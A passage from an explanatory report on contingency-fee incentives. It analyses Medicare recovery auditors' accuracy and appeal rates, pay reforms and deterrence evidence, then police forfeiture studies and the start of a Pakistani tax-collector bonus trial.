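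### How 97 percent accuracy fits with 42 percent reversed

In the same year that providers won 42 percent of first-level appeals, the auditors' accuracy rates ranged from 96.8 to 98.9 percent. CMS gets these rates from an independent contractor, which checks a random sample of each auditor's findings every month. In fiscal 2014 the samples totaled nearly 1,200 bills per auditor, enough to estimate each rate to within about one percentage point. Sampling error therefore can't explain the gap between the accuracy rates and the appeal results.

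Selective appeals explain some of the gap between the overturn rate and the accuracy rate. Suppose 970 of 1,000 findings are right, and providers appeal all 30 wrong ones and 42 of the right ones. If every appeal is decided correctly, the overturn rate is 42 percent and the accuracy rate is 97 percent, with no error in either measurement.

The fiscal 2014 figures show this kind of selection. Findings on doctors' and equipment suppliers' bills averaged under $200. There were 34 first-level appeals for every 100 of these findings, and half of the appeals succeeded. Findings on Part A bills averaged about $4,000. There were 87 first-level appeals for every 100 of these, and 12 percent succeeded. Providers seem to have appealed small findings mainly when they had a good case, and large ones almost routinely. It is unknown how many of the unappealed small findings were also wrong.

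But if only 3 percent of findings are wrong and appeals are decided correctly, appeals can't reverse more than 3 percent of findings, however carefully providers choose which ones to appeal. In fiscal 2022, first-level reversals alone equaled about 12 percent of the bills on which auditors collected overpayments. The comparison is rough, because some of the reversed findings were never collected and others came from the year before. Still, 12 percent is about four times 3 percent, and something other than providers' choice of appeals must explain the difference.

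CMS offers several reasons why auditors' decisions are reversed on appeal. Providers often produce documents that they had not given the auditor. They can also repair a bill, for instance by adding a missing code that makes it payable. In such cases the auditor was right about the bill it reviewed, and CMS would like to count these reversals separately. Judges must also give weight to CMS's manuals and the claims contractors' local coverage policies, but they aren't bound by them as the auditors are.

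The last reason can't explain reversals at the first level, where no judge is involved. Who reviews the appeal seems to matter there. In fiscal 2022, providers wholly or partly won 31 percent of first-level appeals on Part A bills in one claims contractor's region and 67 percent in another's. The regions had different hospitals and in some cases different auditors, so the reviewers may not account for the whole difference. But the claims contractor that decides the appeal also paid the original bill, and it may read the rules more generously than the auditor does.

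Timing adds to the confusion because the accuracy sample covers findings from roughly the past year, while a judge's decision may concern a finding made several years earlier, under another rule or by another firm.

Accuracy scores and appeal results also differ widely outside the audit program, which suggests that contingency fees aren't needed to produce the gap. Palmetto, a claims contractor, checks home health requests before Medicare pays and earns no percentage of what it refuses. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, reports that Palmetto's accuracy rate was 100 percent in fiscal 2023 and 97.7 percent in 2024. Over the same two years, the share of its denials overturned on first appeal rose from 35.4 to 51.6 percent. CMS measures accuracy there the same way it does in the audit program. A reviewer who sees the same file and applies the same manual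 will mostly agree with the original decision, while an appeal comes from someone who thinks the decision was wrong and may bring in a new file.

Hospitals and CMS can therefore both cite real numbers. Hospitals point out that reviewers other than CMS's own overturn a third to a half of the contested findings they examine, and that many providers can't afford to contest small findings. CMS answers that most findings stand, that error should be measured from a random sample, and that a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the auditor was wrong.

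CMS is right that the overturn rate exaggerates the share of bad findings. But the accuracy rate is weak evidence that Medicare was entitled to the money, which is what matters for overreach. It is good evidence that auditors applied CMS's manuals as CMS wanted to the documents they had. The share of bad findings in these years was probably above the 3 percent or so that the accuracy samples imply and well below the roughly 40 percent of appeals that providers won.

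### Where the 72 percent comes from

In fiscal 2010, administrative law judges decided 72 percent of hospitals' Medicare Part A appeals fully in the hospital's favor, according to *Improvements Are Needed at the Administrative Law Judge Level of Medicare Appeals*, a 2012 report by the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services. For appeals of every kind, the share decided fully for the appellant was 56 percent. Critics of the auditors often cite the 72 percent figure as the share of appeals that hospitals win.

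The figure is accurate but is weak evidence about recovery auditors. It covers Part A hospital appeals regardless of which contractor had refused or taken back the payment. It also dates from the year before auditors began reviewing short stays, when the national program had corrected only $92.3 million. It describes the third level of appeal, which a hospital reaches only after losing twice and deciding the case is still worth pursuing. The closest later figure for the auditors' own findings is the 58 percent that providers won on the merits before judges in fiscal 2014.

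Neither number can be used as the probability that a new finding is wrong. But judges disagreed so often with reviewers who had already upheld the finding that the two lower levels of appeal may be unreliable.

### The backlog

Appeals arrived faster than judges could decide them. According to the federal appeals court that later heard the hospitals' case, the judges' office received 59,600 appeals in fiscal 2011 and more than 384,000 in fiscal 2013. Not all of these came from recovery audits, but CMS acknowledged that challenges to the auditors' short-stay findings had contributed to the backlog and that funding for judges had grown only moderately. In July 2013 the office stopped assigning most new provider appeals to judges. A year later more than 800,000 appeals were waiting. Judges have 90 days by law to decide an appeal, but the court noted that at the pace it observed, some could take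 a decade.

The American Hospital Association and three hospital systems sued in May 2014 to make the department meet its deadlines. That August, CMS offered to pay hospitals 68 percent of the value of their disputed short-stay bills if they dropped the appeals. A hospital had to settle all its eligible bills or none, so it couldn't take the money on weak cases and keep fighting the strong ones.

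On a $10,000 bill, the offer paid $6,800 immediately. A hospital with a 58 percent chance of winning before a judge could expect $5,800 on average, and one with a 72 percent chance could expect $7,200, but both would have to wait years and pay legal costs. Most hospitals had good reason to accept. By June 2015, CMS had settled with more than 1,900 of them and paid about $1.3 billion for about 300,000 bills. It paid the same 68 percent whether the auditor had been right or wrong, so Medicare gave up much of what it was owed on the valid findings.

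A district judge dismissed the lawsuit in December 2014, and the appeals court revived it in 2016. The district judge then ordered the department to clear the backlog by the end of 2020, but the appeals court threw out that order in 2017 because the judge had not established that the department could lawfully comply. After Congress provided more money for hearings, the judge set a new schedule in November 2018 that required the department to clear the backlog by the end of fiscal 2022.

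Little of this appears in the program's published returns. For fiscal 2014, CMS reported $1.6 billion returned to Medicare's trust funds after costs. That figure leaves out the cost of the judges and the Appeals Council, which other parts of the department paid for. It also subtracts only first-level reversals, although higher levels of appeal reversed another 82,000 findings that year, and Medicare may already have collected on some of those. The fiscal 2015 accounts subtract $41 million for reversals, about 3 percent of what the settlement cost. The auditors' fee did not depend on how long a hospital waited for a hearing, so an auditor earned as much from a finding that added to the queue and survived appeal as from one that nobody disputed.

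## How Medicare changed its auditors' pay, and what followed

CMS has revised its auditors' pay several times since the 2005 trial, usually after complaints from hospitals and doctors. Over the same years it changed which bills the auditors could review, so it is hard to attribute any result to the pay changes alone.

### Keeping the fee after losing

During the trial, an auditor returned its fee if the provider won at the first level of appeal but kept it if the provider won later, according to CMS's evaluation of the trial, *The Medicare Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program* (2008). GAO's full report of March 2010 likewise describes auditors keeping their fees only after reversals at the second through fifth levels. GAO's testimony in July 2010 left out this limit and described auditors keeping their fees even when an appeal later reversed the finding.

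So if a hospital lost its first appeal over a $10,000 bill but won its second, Medicare returned the $10,000, and an auditor on a 12.5 percent fee still kept $1,250.

CMS did this because it feared that no firm would bid if it might have to return fees years later. The trial was also authorized for only three years, and CMS had no legal power to take money back from a firm whose contract had ended. One auditor, PRG-Schultz in California, volunteered to return fees on its later losses anyway. California rehabilitation facilities still complained that PRG was misreading Medicare's criteria, and CMS subtracted $14.0 million from the trial's returns for re-reviews of PRG's findings on such facilities.

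The bill auditors collected nearly half of their $980 million in the last quarter of the trial. CMS attributes the growth in collections partly to the fee, because the firms started with no budget and used their fees to hire reviewers. But a rush to collect before the contracts ended could have produced a similar rise in the quarterly totals.

### Refunds at every level

The national program required auditors to refund their fee if a decision was reversed at any level of appeal. But *Exhibit 10.5*, the text of one national contract, requires repayment if the reversal comes during the contract's period of performance. Some appeals took years, so an auditor might have kept its fee if the reversal came late enough.

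CMS expected the refund to change what auditors looked for. Part B Insider's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says* quotes Amy Reese, a CMS project officer, saying the refund would encourage auditors to "stick to clear-cut, black and white issues".

They did the opposite. Inpatient hospital bills had accounted for 85 percent of the overpayments collected in the trial, which CMS attributed partly to the contingency fee. By fiscal 2013 the share was above 94 percent, much of it from disputed short stays. CMS had approved the reviews of those stays, so the auditors weren't solely responsible.

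Providers' success rate on appeal didn't change much either. In an update through June 2008, CMS reported that 35,819 of 102,705 appealed trial findings (34.9 percent) had been reversed. The nearest equivalent for fiscal 2013 is about 30 percent, though auditors were reviewing different bills by then, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

The bids also suggest that firms did not expect the stricter refund rule to cost them much. Fees in the trial came to $187.2 million on $1.03 billion of corrections, or about 18 percent. The four national firms accepted the stricter rule for 9.0 to 12.5 percent. The trial had shown bidders that the work could be profitable, which probably pushed prices down, but firms that expected to refund a lot would have asked for more. Theory predicts that firms will charge little extra for accepting a refund rule when most wrong findings stand.

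According to GAO, CMS also set targets for the national auditors: 90 percent accuracy in the first contract year, with less than 10 percent of their claims overturned on appeal that year and less than 5 percent the next. CMS planned to consider accuracy scores when it renewed contracts. But providers complained that auditors faced no penalty for high overturn rates or low accuracy, according to *Recovery Audit Program Improvements*, CMS's announcement of later reforms. CMS's published overturn rate for fiscal 2013 was 9.3 percent of findings, nearly twice the second-year target.

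### Thresholds, delays and fewer records

The reforms took effect in stages, after CMS had restricted what the auditors could review. The dates for 2015 and 2016 come from a later CMS progress report, *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2016).

| From | Change | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Auditors may not question whether newly admitted patients needed to be inpatients; the two-midnight rule replaces the old standard | Which bills auditors can review |
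| February 2014 | No new record requests; mostly automated reviews from August | How much auditors can review |
| May 2015 | 95 percent accuracy floor; 10 percent ceiling on first-level overturns | Future volume, if the auditor misses |
| January 2016 | Providers with more denials face more record requests | Where auditors can review |
| October 2016 | No fee until the second appeal level is over | When auditors get paid |

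An auditor whose accuracy falls below 95 percent is allowed fewer record requests, and the cut grows if its accuracy stays below that level. An auditor that exceeds the overturn ceiling goes on a corrective action plan, which can include fewer record requests or a halt to certain reviews. Overturned denials don't count toward the ceiling if they were for missing documents or if the provider corrected the bill during the appeal.

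These volume limits are the closest CMS has come to a reversal penalty. They reduce an auditor's future profit, which can hurt it more than returning a fee. But they are blunt, since an auditor whose accuracy slips from 99 percent to 96 loses no requests. Medicare also loses when requests are cut. At the fiscal 2022 error rate of 34 percent, 1,000 fewer requests would spare providers about 660 fruitless ones but leave about 340 payment errors unfound.

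The January 2016 change sensibly directs more scrutiny to providers that bill badly. But if an auditor's own denials count toward a provider's denial rate, each wrong denial that stands also helps the auditor get more records from that provider.

Before October 2016, CMS paid the auditor as soon as Medicare collected. Now it pays for an uncontested finding after the 120 days that a provider has to appeal. Payment for a finding contested through two levels of appeal could take 420 days if everyone used the full time. If the auditor's money costs it 10 percent a year, the extra 300 days on a $1,250 fee cost about $100, far less than the penalty of about $2,857 needed to stop a $10,000 claim the auditor knows is wrong. The wait is also just as long for a valid finding. The main benefit of the delay is that CMS holds the fee during the first two appeals, so it doesn't have to recover money from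 a firm that may have left the program.

Another reform reduced the harm to hospitals from a short-stay finding without changing the auditors' fee. A hospital has one year from the date of service to submit a bill, but auditors could look back three years. If a hospital lost its inpatient payment after that first year, it could no longer bill for outpatient care instead. Since May 2015, auditors have had only six months from the date of service to review a patient's status if the hospital billed within three months.

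### The 2025 contract as a reward function

The contract that CMS issued in April 2025 adds bonuses for accuracy, for winning appeals and for speed. The two regions it doesn't cover have older contracts, which CMS dates to 2021 and 2023. The auditor's percentage works out as:

fee = base fee + 0.2 × (accuracy rate − 95) + 0.1 × (appeals upheld − 90) + recency bonus

"Appeals upheld" is the percentage of first-level appeals that providers lose. Either bracket counts as zero if it is negative.

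| Bonus | Largest value | Worth on a $10,000 recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 100 percent | 1.0 point | $100 |
| All first-level appeals upheld | 1.0 point | $100 |
| Bill paid less than 6 months earlier | 1.5 points | $150 |
| Bill paid 6 to 12 months earlier | 1.0 point | $100 |

An auditor that had perfect scores and reviewed only the newest bills would earn an extra 3.5 percentage points on its fee. With a base fee of 12.5 percent, it would get $1,600 on a $10,000 recovery, and $1,250 of that would still be the base fee for recovering money.

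Auditors earn more for speed than for perfect accuracy, and speed is easier to achieve. They only have to choose recent bills, though they must wait at least 60 days after payment before requesting records. CMS rewards speed because it believes reviewing recent claims has the most effect on how providers bill. This adds a small reward for prevention, which the original fee lacked.

The appeals bonus starts too high to motivate most auditors. In fiscal 2022, providers won 42 percent of first-level appeals, so at most 58 percent of the appealed decisions were upheld. An auditor that raised the share of its decisions upheld on appeal from 58 to 75 percent would earn nothing extra. CMS calculates the rate separately for each review topic, so some topics may have higher rates.

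The bonus also depends on which findings providers appeal. In the earlier example of 970 right findings and 30 wrong ones, 58 percent of the contested findings were upheld on appeal, too few to earn a bonus. If providers had appealed 300 of the right findings instead of 42, the figure would have been 91 percent, and the auditor would have earned a bonus for the same work.

The accuracy bonus is a stronger incentive than its size suggests, because it applies to everything the auditor recovers. Suppose those 1,000 findings average $2,200, as collected overpayments did in fiscal 2022. At 97 percent accuracy, the bonus is worth $8,800. One more wrong finding lowers the accuracy rate, which reduces the bonus across all recoveries by a total of about $400.

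The lost bonus is enough to deter a wrong finding of $2,200, which would bring in only about $98 on average under the earlier assumptions that 28 percent of wrong findings are reversed and filing costs $100. But a wrong $10,000 finding would bring in $800, leaving about $400 after the lost bonus. The deterrent is weakest where a mistake does the most harm, because the fee rises with the dollar value of a finding while the accuracy rate counts all findings equally. It also applies only to errors that CMS's reviewer would catch. If the reviewer agrees with a finding and a judge later rejects it, the accuracy rate doesn't change.

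An auditor still earns nothing from a reversed finding, but it pays no penalty. CMS deducts any fee it has already paid from the auditor's next invoice, but doesn't charge the auditor for the provider's legal costs or the months the provider went without its money. The auditor must help defend its findings, joining as a full party in at least half of the cases that reach a judge and taking part in at least half of the rest. This makes contested findings more expensive for the auditor, whether or not they were correct.

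Most of the remaining restraint comes from limits on the number of findings and the choice of bills. CMS may withdraw a review topic, reduce the number of records an auditor can request or end the contract if the auditor performs poorly. No auditor can select a bill just because it is large, and auditors get no fee on recoveries under $25. Claims contractors adjust only a set number of an auditor's findings each month. Auditors need CMS's approval to use AI, and a certified coder must make the decision when software suggests a billing code. Unlike the fee refund, these rules keep auditors from filing findings in bulk when each takes little effort to file.

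CMS's latest published results are for fiscal 2024, so they can't show whether the 2025 terms changed anything.

### Recoveries

Recoveries collapsed too early for the pay reforms to have caused most of the drop. The accuracy floor applied only to the last four and a half months of fiscal 2015, and most of that year's drop was in inpatient bills, which the short-stay ban targeted.

Collections on bills the ban didn't cover also fell, from about $370 million to $135 million. The freeze on record requests and the delayed contracts are the most likely causes, since both began before the reforms, but annual totals can't rule out some effect from the new thresholds.

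Delaying the fee did not visibly reduce collections. Auditors collected $404 million in fiscal 2016, just before the delay began, and $465 million in fiscal 2022.

The effects of the two-midnight rule also can't be separated from those of the ban. Both applied to the same short stays from October 2013, so auditors had no period in which they could enforce the new rule freely. A clearer standard might have reduced disputed findings by itself, but the ban made that impossible to test.

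Lower recoveries aren't necessarily an improvement. MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, cites an estimate of $28.8 billion in improper payments in traditional Medicare in fiscal 2025. The $382 million that auditors recovered in fiscal 2024 is about 1 percent of that. CMS's restrictions stopped many doubtful findings, but very likely many valid ones too.

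### Overturns and the 10 percent ceiling

Providers won 23 percent of first-level appeals in fiscal 2014, before the ceiling existed, and 42 percent in fiscal 2022. The 2022 rate is far above the 10 percent ceiling, but the ceiling excludes reversals due to missing documents or corrected bills. Those would have to account for about 85 percent of reversals to bring the rate below 10 percent. If CMS measures overturns against all findings, as its earlier target did, the starting rate is about 12 percent, and the exclusions would need to cover only about 15 percent of reversals. An auditor could therefore be well above or well below the ceiling, depending on which definition CMS uses.

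The rise from 23 to 42 percent also doesn't show that auditors became less careful. Hospitals had routinely appealed inpatient findings, mostly without success, and this held down the 2014 average. When those cases disappeared, the average would have risen even if the auditors had worked as before. The published figures don't separate this change in the mix of cases from any effect of the new thresholds.

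### Underpayments

Auditors that pursue accuracy should also find money that Medicare owes to providers. Underpayments made up about 4 percent of corrections in the trial, about 3 percent in fiscal 2013 and about 8 percent in fiscal 2022.

The fiscal 2022 share comes to about $40 million in underpayments, less than half the $102.4 million that Snell reported for fiscal 2013. The share rose only because the overpayments found fell even further.

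Pay does not explain either movement well. The trial at first paid auditors nothing for finding underpayments, but from March 2006 it paid them the same percentage as for overpayments. Auditors had collected only about $1.4 million in overpayments by the end of that month, so there is almost no record from before the change to compare with later results.

The definition of an underpayment also keeps the share low. Under the 2025 contract, a heart tracing that a hospital performed but forgot to bill for doesn't count as an underpayment, although the auditor could take money back and earn a fee if the hospital billed for a tracing it never performed.

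## Natural experiments: audited hospitals and police who keep what they seize

A natural experiment compares people who were exposed to a policy because of a border, a rule or an accident with similar people who were not. Medicare's audits need this kind of study because the auditors choose their own targets. A hospital that admits too many patients attracts more audits, so a plain comparison of heavily and lightly audited hospitals would confuse the effect of the audits with the reason for them. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2023, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024) avoids this problem by comparing neighboring hospitals that had different auditors and, separately, patients who reached the same emergency room a few hours apart.

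### Neighbors with different auditors

Each of the four audit firms had its own region, and the regional borders followed state lines. When Medicare let the firms start questioning short hospital stays in 2011, their review rates differed widely. At one Oklahoma hospital near a border, the auditor reviewed 1.44 percent of admissions. Across the line in Kansas, another firm reviewed an average of 5.42 percent at the hospitals within 100 miles.

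Shi followed 510 hospitals near these borders from 2007 to 2015. She used a freedom of information request to obtain records of 4.5 million audits of inpatient stays, which she matched to Medicare's bills. To keep a hospital's own conduct from biasing the result, she measured its exposure to audits by how often the firm audited other hospitals in the same state.

Where auditors reviewed one more admission in every hundred, hospitals admitted 1.1 percent fewer Medicare patients in 2011 and 1.9 percent fewer in 2012. Short stays had fallen 4.6 percent by 2012, while longer stays hardly changed. Shi found no such difference at state borders within a region, where hospitals on both sides had the same auditor.

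Admissions stayed down in 2014 and 2015, after most of the auditing had stopped. One likely reason is that hospitals that faced more audits more often installed or upgraded software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules while the doctor is deciding whether to admit. Their administrative costs rose by 1.5 percent in 2011 and then returned to normal, which looks more like a one-time investment than continuing paperwork.

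For a typical hospital near a border, one more audit per hundred admissions in 2011 had these effects by 2015:

| Effect | Amount | Counted in the auditor's fee? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the auditors took back | $721,000, or $232,000 if Medicare returned 68 percent in the settlement | Yes |
| Medicare spending on admissions that no longer happened | about $1,850,000 | No |
| Hospitals' cost of complying | $455,000 | No |

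The audits cost Medicare $88,000 and saved it $24 for every dollar it spent. It would have saved $29 per dollar if it had kept everything the auditors took back. Deterrence accounts for 89 percent of the savings in the lower estimate and 72 percent in the higher one, because hospitals stopped making some admissions. Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved.

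The range of $24 to $29 reflects only the two ways of treating the settlement, and the statistical uncertainty is much larger. The estimated drop in Medicare's inpatient payments averaged 1.7 percent over 2011 to 2015, with a standard error of 1.4, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence for a drop in short stays is stronger. Shi's estimate of $9.28 billion in national savings also assumes that hospitals everywhere responded as those near the borders did.

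### What the fee left out

Medicare's auditors earned a percentage of the money they brought back, and Medicare's reports to Congress counted that money. But most of the savings came from bills that hospitals never sent, so this one-sided pay left out most of the benefit as well as the costs.

The auditors had no reason to want those savings, since each one removed a possible fee. Hospitals still avoided the admissions because they wanted to keep their money. Paying auditors for this prevention would have been difficult, since nobody can list the admissions that didn't take place. Shi needed nine years of data and borders that happened to suit the study to estimate their number.

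Leaving out deterrence can also make a program look far worse than it is. Shi (2024), in *MVPF Appendix to Monitoring For Waste*, calculates that hospitals and patients gave up $1.52 for each dollar Medicare gained through 2013. If the audits had only taken money back and deterred nothing, the figure would be $8.05. The calculation counts the auditors' fees as Medicare's only cost and leaves out the judges who heard the appeals, so the true figure is somewhat higher than $1.52.

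### Whether patients were worse off

Fewer admissions are a saving only if the patients didn't need them. Shi tested this with the two-midnight rule of 2013, which counts midnights from the patient's arrival. A patient who needs 26 hours of care stays past two midnights if she arrives at 11 p.m. but only one if she arrives at 1 a.m., so a reviewer can question the later arrival's admission.

Shi used Florida's records, which give the hour of arrival, to compare Medicare patients who came to emergency rooms in the three hours before midnight with those who came in the three hours after. Once the rule took effect, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit the later arrivals and 0.7 points more likely to keep them for outpatient observation. The share they sent home didn't change.

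Much of the "deterred care" was therefore still provided, but billed under a cheaper category. In Shi's border hospitals, Medicare paid an average of $5,640 for an inpatient stay in 2010 and $1,671 for an observation stay. Shi notes in *Appendix to Monitoring for Waste* that patients often can't tell the two apart. This similarity makes serious harm less likely, but it also means hospitals reduced their bills by more than their care.

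Patients who arrived after midnight were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30, 60 or 90 days. This is weak evidence that the lost admissions did no harm, because only 0.7 percent of the patients lost one. If one in five of them had returned as a result, the overall rate would have risen by 0.14 percentage points, which is less than the 90-day estimate's standard error of 0.2 points. The test is better for patients of middling severity, whose chance of admission fell by up to 5 points, or a quarter. Shi found no significant rise in returns among them either. The Florida records don't show deaths, but a rougher analysis of the border hospitals found no increase in deaths within 30 days of an emergency visit.

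CMS also barred recovery auditors from questioning new short stays when it introduced the rule, so hospitals were probably responding to the rule itself, to reviews by Medicare's other contractors, or to the chance that the auditors would come back. The Florida results are good evidence about what happens to patients when hospitals fear a denial, whoever issues it, but weaker evidence about the effect of the contingency fee.

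### What Shi's comparisons can't settle

Shi didn't re-examine individual denials, so her results can't show how many were correct. Fear of a denial, correct or not, can keep a hospital from admitting a patient, and the avoided admission counts as savings either way. The evidence on returning patients suggests that the admissions hospitals gave up were mostly of low value, but that doesn't mean Medicare was entitled to take back payments for earlier admissions.

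She also can't say whether salaried auditors would have done as well. All four firms worked for a contingency fee, and they differed at the borders in how many audits they did. A hospital that might lose $10,000 has the same reason to be careful whether the reviewer earns a commission or a salary. The fee may have mattered mainly because it paid for so many reviews without an appropriation from Congress. If so, salaried auditors doing as many reviews might have deterred as much and had less reason to press doubtful claims.

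Hospitals that were rural, for-profit, smaller or outside a chain responded most strongly. They may have had more unnecessary admissions to cut, or been less able to fight a denial.

### Police budgets and seized property

US police departments allow a comparison that Medicare can't, because the share an agency keeps differs from state to state. Under civil asset forfeiture, police seize property they suspect is linked to a crime, and the government brings a civil case against the property itself, usually without having to convict the owner. According to the Reason Foundation's *How civil forfeiture targets everyday Americans, not kingpins*, police and prosecutors in 43 states may keep 50 to 100 percent of the revenue. The arrangement resembles the moiety, the share of a seizure that governments once paid to customs officers.

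*To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) quotes the police chief of Columbia, Missouri, describing seized money as "kind of like pennies from heaven". But a department keeps the money only if the local government lets it, because a county whose police seize $100,000 can cut their budget by $100,000 the next year.

*Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004) compared county budgets with police seizures during the 1990s. For each dollar that police seized through a federal sharing program, counties cut the next year's police budget by between $0.95 and $1.55, depending on the method, with wide margins of error. They took back perhaps 25 to 40 cents of each dollar seized under state law, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Counties with deficits took back more.

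Police responded to how much of the proceeds they kept after counties took some back. In five states with detailed records, police seized an average of $1.14 per resident each year under state law. Letting them keep another 10 percentage points of the proceeds was associated with 19 cents more in seizures per resident, and with 28 cents more in counties that took little back. Where police could keep more, a larger share of their drug arrests was for possession and a smaller share for sale. Baicker and Jacobson give an example from the 1980s, when New York City police put roadblocks on the southbound side of a highway, where they could catch drug buyers carrying cash, rather than on the northbound side, where sellers were carrying drugs.

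The main objection is that none of the five states changed its sharing rule during the years studied, so the evidence comes from comparing states with one another. A state that is keen on drug enforcement might both seize more and let its police keep more. The evidence that counties take the money back is stronger, because it tracks changes within the same counties over time. This also means that the written commission can be a poor guide to an agent's incentive, since the effective commission is zero if a county cuts the police budget by a dollar for every dollar the police keep.

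### Arrests when money is short

The profit motive should be strongest in places short of money, so Makowsky and colleagues tested whether local deficits affected arrests differently in states where police could keep at least half of what they seized. Their data covered 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states from 2002 to 2012.

They did, for some people. Their estimates imply that when a local deficit grew by 10 percent of spending, drug arrests of Black people fell by about 12 percent where police couldn't keep the proceeds of seizures, but barely changed where they could. Arrests of Hispanic people followed a similar pattern, while drug arrests of white people didn't respond to either condition. Arrests for violent crimes, which bring in little money, showed little sign of the pattern once the researchers accounted for drug arrests.

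Tight budgets seem to have reduced these arrests except where the arrests could help pay for themselves. This narrower description fits the figures from Makowsky and colleagues better than their own, which is that arrests increased when money was short. The incentive still had an effect, but a less dramatic one than they describe.

The comparison also depends on a small group, the 11 percent of observations that came from states where police couldn't keep most of the proceeds. Anything else unusual about how those states handle deficits would distort the result. Police there can sometimes get a share through the federal program instead, which would make the measured effect too small.

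### Starting and stopping the payments

Two other studies examine the effects of legal changes. Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski (2017), in *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives*, studied the 1984 act that created the federal sharing program, which let local police keep up to 90 percent of a seizure at first and 80 percent later. The act offered a great deal to police in California and New York, who had kept nothing, but little to police in Texas and Florida, who already kept everything under state law.

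Reported crime fell by about 17 percent in counties where the act made the most difference, relative to the others, or by about 10 percent when the researchers gave larger counties more weight. Most of the drop was in theft and burglary. Drug arrests rose by about 37 percent from 1988 onward, while arrests for other crimes didn't clearly change. Road deaths increased, apparently because police spent less time on traffic. These results are close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts for a job with one paid task and several unpaid ones, although that simple account leaves out the real benefit of lower crime.

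The same act also raised drug penalties and led to new federal sentencing guidelines. Kantor and colleagues acknowledge that if police in the affected states responded more strongly to those changes than police elsewhere, their estimate of forfeiture's effect would include that response. The timing adds to the doubt, because drug arrests rose four years after the sharing began but only a year after the guidelines took effect in 1987. The researchers attribute the delay to the time departments needed to set up drug units.

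New Mexico made the opposite change in 2015, when it abolished civil forfeiture, kept forfeiture after a criminal conviction, and sent all proceeds to the state's general fund. *Does Civil Forfeiture Fight Crime?* (McDonald, Weeks and Carpenter, 2024) used nine years of monthly data and found that crime did not get worse compared with control states. An earlier version of the study, described in the Institute for Justice's *Eliminating Civil Forfeiture Does Not Increase Crime*, used counties in Colorado and Texas as controls. Arrest rates did not fall either, according to the Institute for Justice's *Study Shows New Mexico’s Civil Forfeiture Reform Did Not Affect Crime Rates* (2024).

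The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against civil forfeiture, produced the study, so an independent replication would be valuable. Finding no effect in one state also doesn't prove there was none. The result counts against the claim that police need forfeiture money to control crime. It is weaker evidence on whether the money distorts their choices, because overall crime and arrest rates could stay the same while police changed whom they stopped and what they searched for.

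Together, the police studies make it likely that letting police keep what they seize shifts their effort toward cases that pay. The size of the shift is uncertain, and the best estimates come from designs with obvious weaknesses. Any reduction in crime is even less certain, since crime fell when the federal payments began but didn't rise when New Mexico's ended.

Fines may not deter people the way audits deterred hospitals in Shi's study. Finlay, Gross and colleagues (2023) used nine natural experiments in five states to study financial penalties of $17 to $6,000 in criminal cases. The penalties had almost no effect on later convictions, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than 0.002 convictions a year. The study covered only people who had already received a penalty, so it did not measure whether the fear of one deters others. Still, a hospital bills Medicare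 thousands of times and can buy software to avoid the next denial, while most defendants have no equivalent.

### Who can contest a wrong claim

Hospitals are also much better able to fight back. They keep the disputed money during the first two levels of appeal, and they can spread the cost of a lawyer over many similar cases. Shi describes a coordinated campaign by hospitals to overwhelm the appeals system, which helped bring about the pause in auditing and the 68 percent settlement.

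Owners whose cars or cash are seized have to go to court to get them back, and few do. Makowsky and colleagues point out that the owner has no right to an appointed lawyer, because the case is against the property. In Illinois, by their account, an owner who wanted to contest a seizure generally had to post a bond of $100 or 10 percent of the property's value, whichever was greater. An owner who lost the case also forfeited the bond and had to pay the government's legal fees.

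In an invented example, police wrongly seize $1,500 and a lawyer would charge $2,000 to recover it. Even an owner who is certain to win would lose $500 by suing, so the seizure will normally stand, and a department that keeps 80 percent gets $1,200. A rule that the department must return the money if it loses in court hardly matters, because the case won't get there. For hospitals, the same weakness appears mainly on small bills.

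An agent paid this way may target people who are likely to pay rather than those least able to resist. LSE's *Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue* (2023) mentions evidence that police under financial pressure ticket wealthier white drivers, who may be more likely to pay. In Ferguson, Missouri, by contrast, the police targeted Black residents. A ticket is worth writing if the driver can pay it and won't fight it, but the drivers most able to pay aren't always the ones least likely to fight.

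It also matters who hears the dispute. The reviewers who decided hospitals' appeals earned no share of what Medicare recovered. In Ferguson, drivers had to contest tickets in the city's court, which helped the city raise money by collecting the fines. The court also added late fees aggressively and declined to consider whether people could pay.

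## A randomized trial with tax collectors in Pakistan

In Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, the government held public lotteries to decide which property tax collectors would earn a share of the extra revenue they brought in. This made it a randomized experiment, for which the comparisons of border hospitals and differing state laws were only rough substitutes. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016), in *Tax Farming Redux*, found that over two years these collectors' revenue rose by about a tenth relative to that of collectors on ordinary salaries, and the going rate for a bribe rose by about a third.

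### What a collector decides

Punjab divides its cities into 482 tax units called circles. Each has 2,000 to 10,000 properties and a team of three: an inspector who sets the tax, a clerk and a constable. Their salaries depend on grade and length of service.

The tax follows a formula that uses facts the inspector supplies. The tax on a rented house is ten times that on an identical owner-occupied house, so an inspector who records a tenant as the owner cuts the bill by 90 percent. The registers were on paper, few people checked them, and a new building appeared in them only if the team added it. The province collected about a fifth as much property tax as comparable places did.

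### Three ways to pay

The trial ran for two fiscal years, from July 2011 to June 2013. By the second year, 218 circles with about 550 staff were on one of three bonus schemes, and the others served as controls.

Under the revenue-only scheme, a team shared an average of 30 percent of the revenue it collected above a benchmark based on past years. The government set the benchmark low enough for most teams to beat it, and a team that fell short lost nothing.

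The "revenue plus" scheme used the same formula but also used an independent survey to rank circles on taxpayer satisfaction and assessment accuracy. Staff in the top third of circles gained about three-quarters of their base salary, and staff in the bottom third lost the same amount from their bonus, but their base salary was never at risk.

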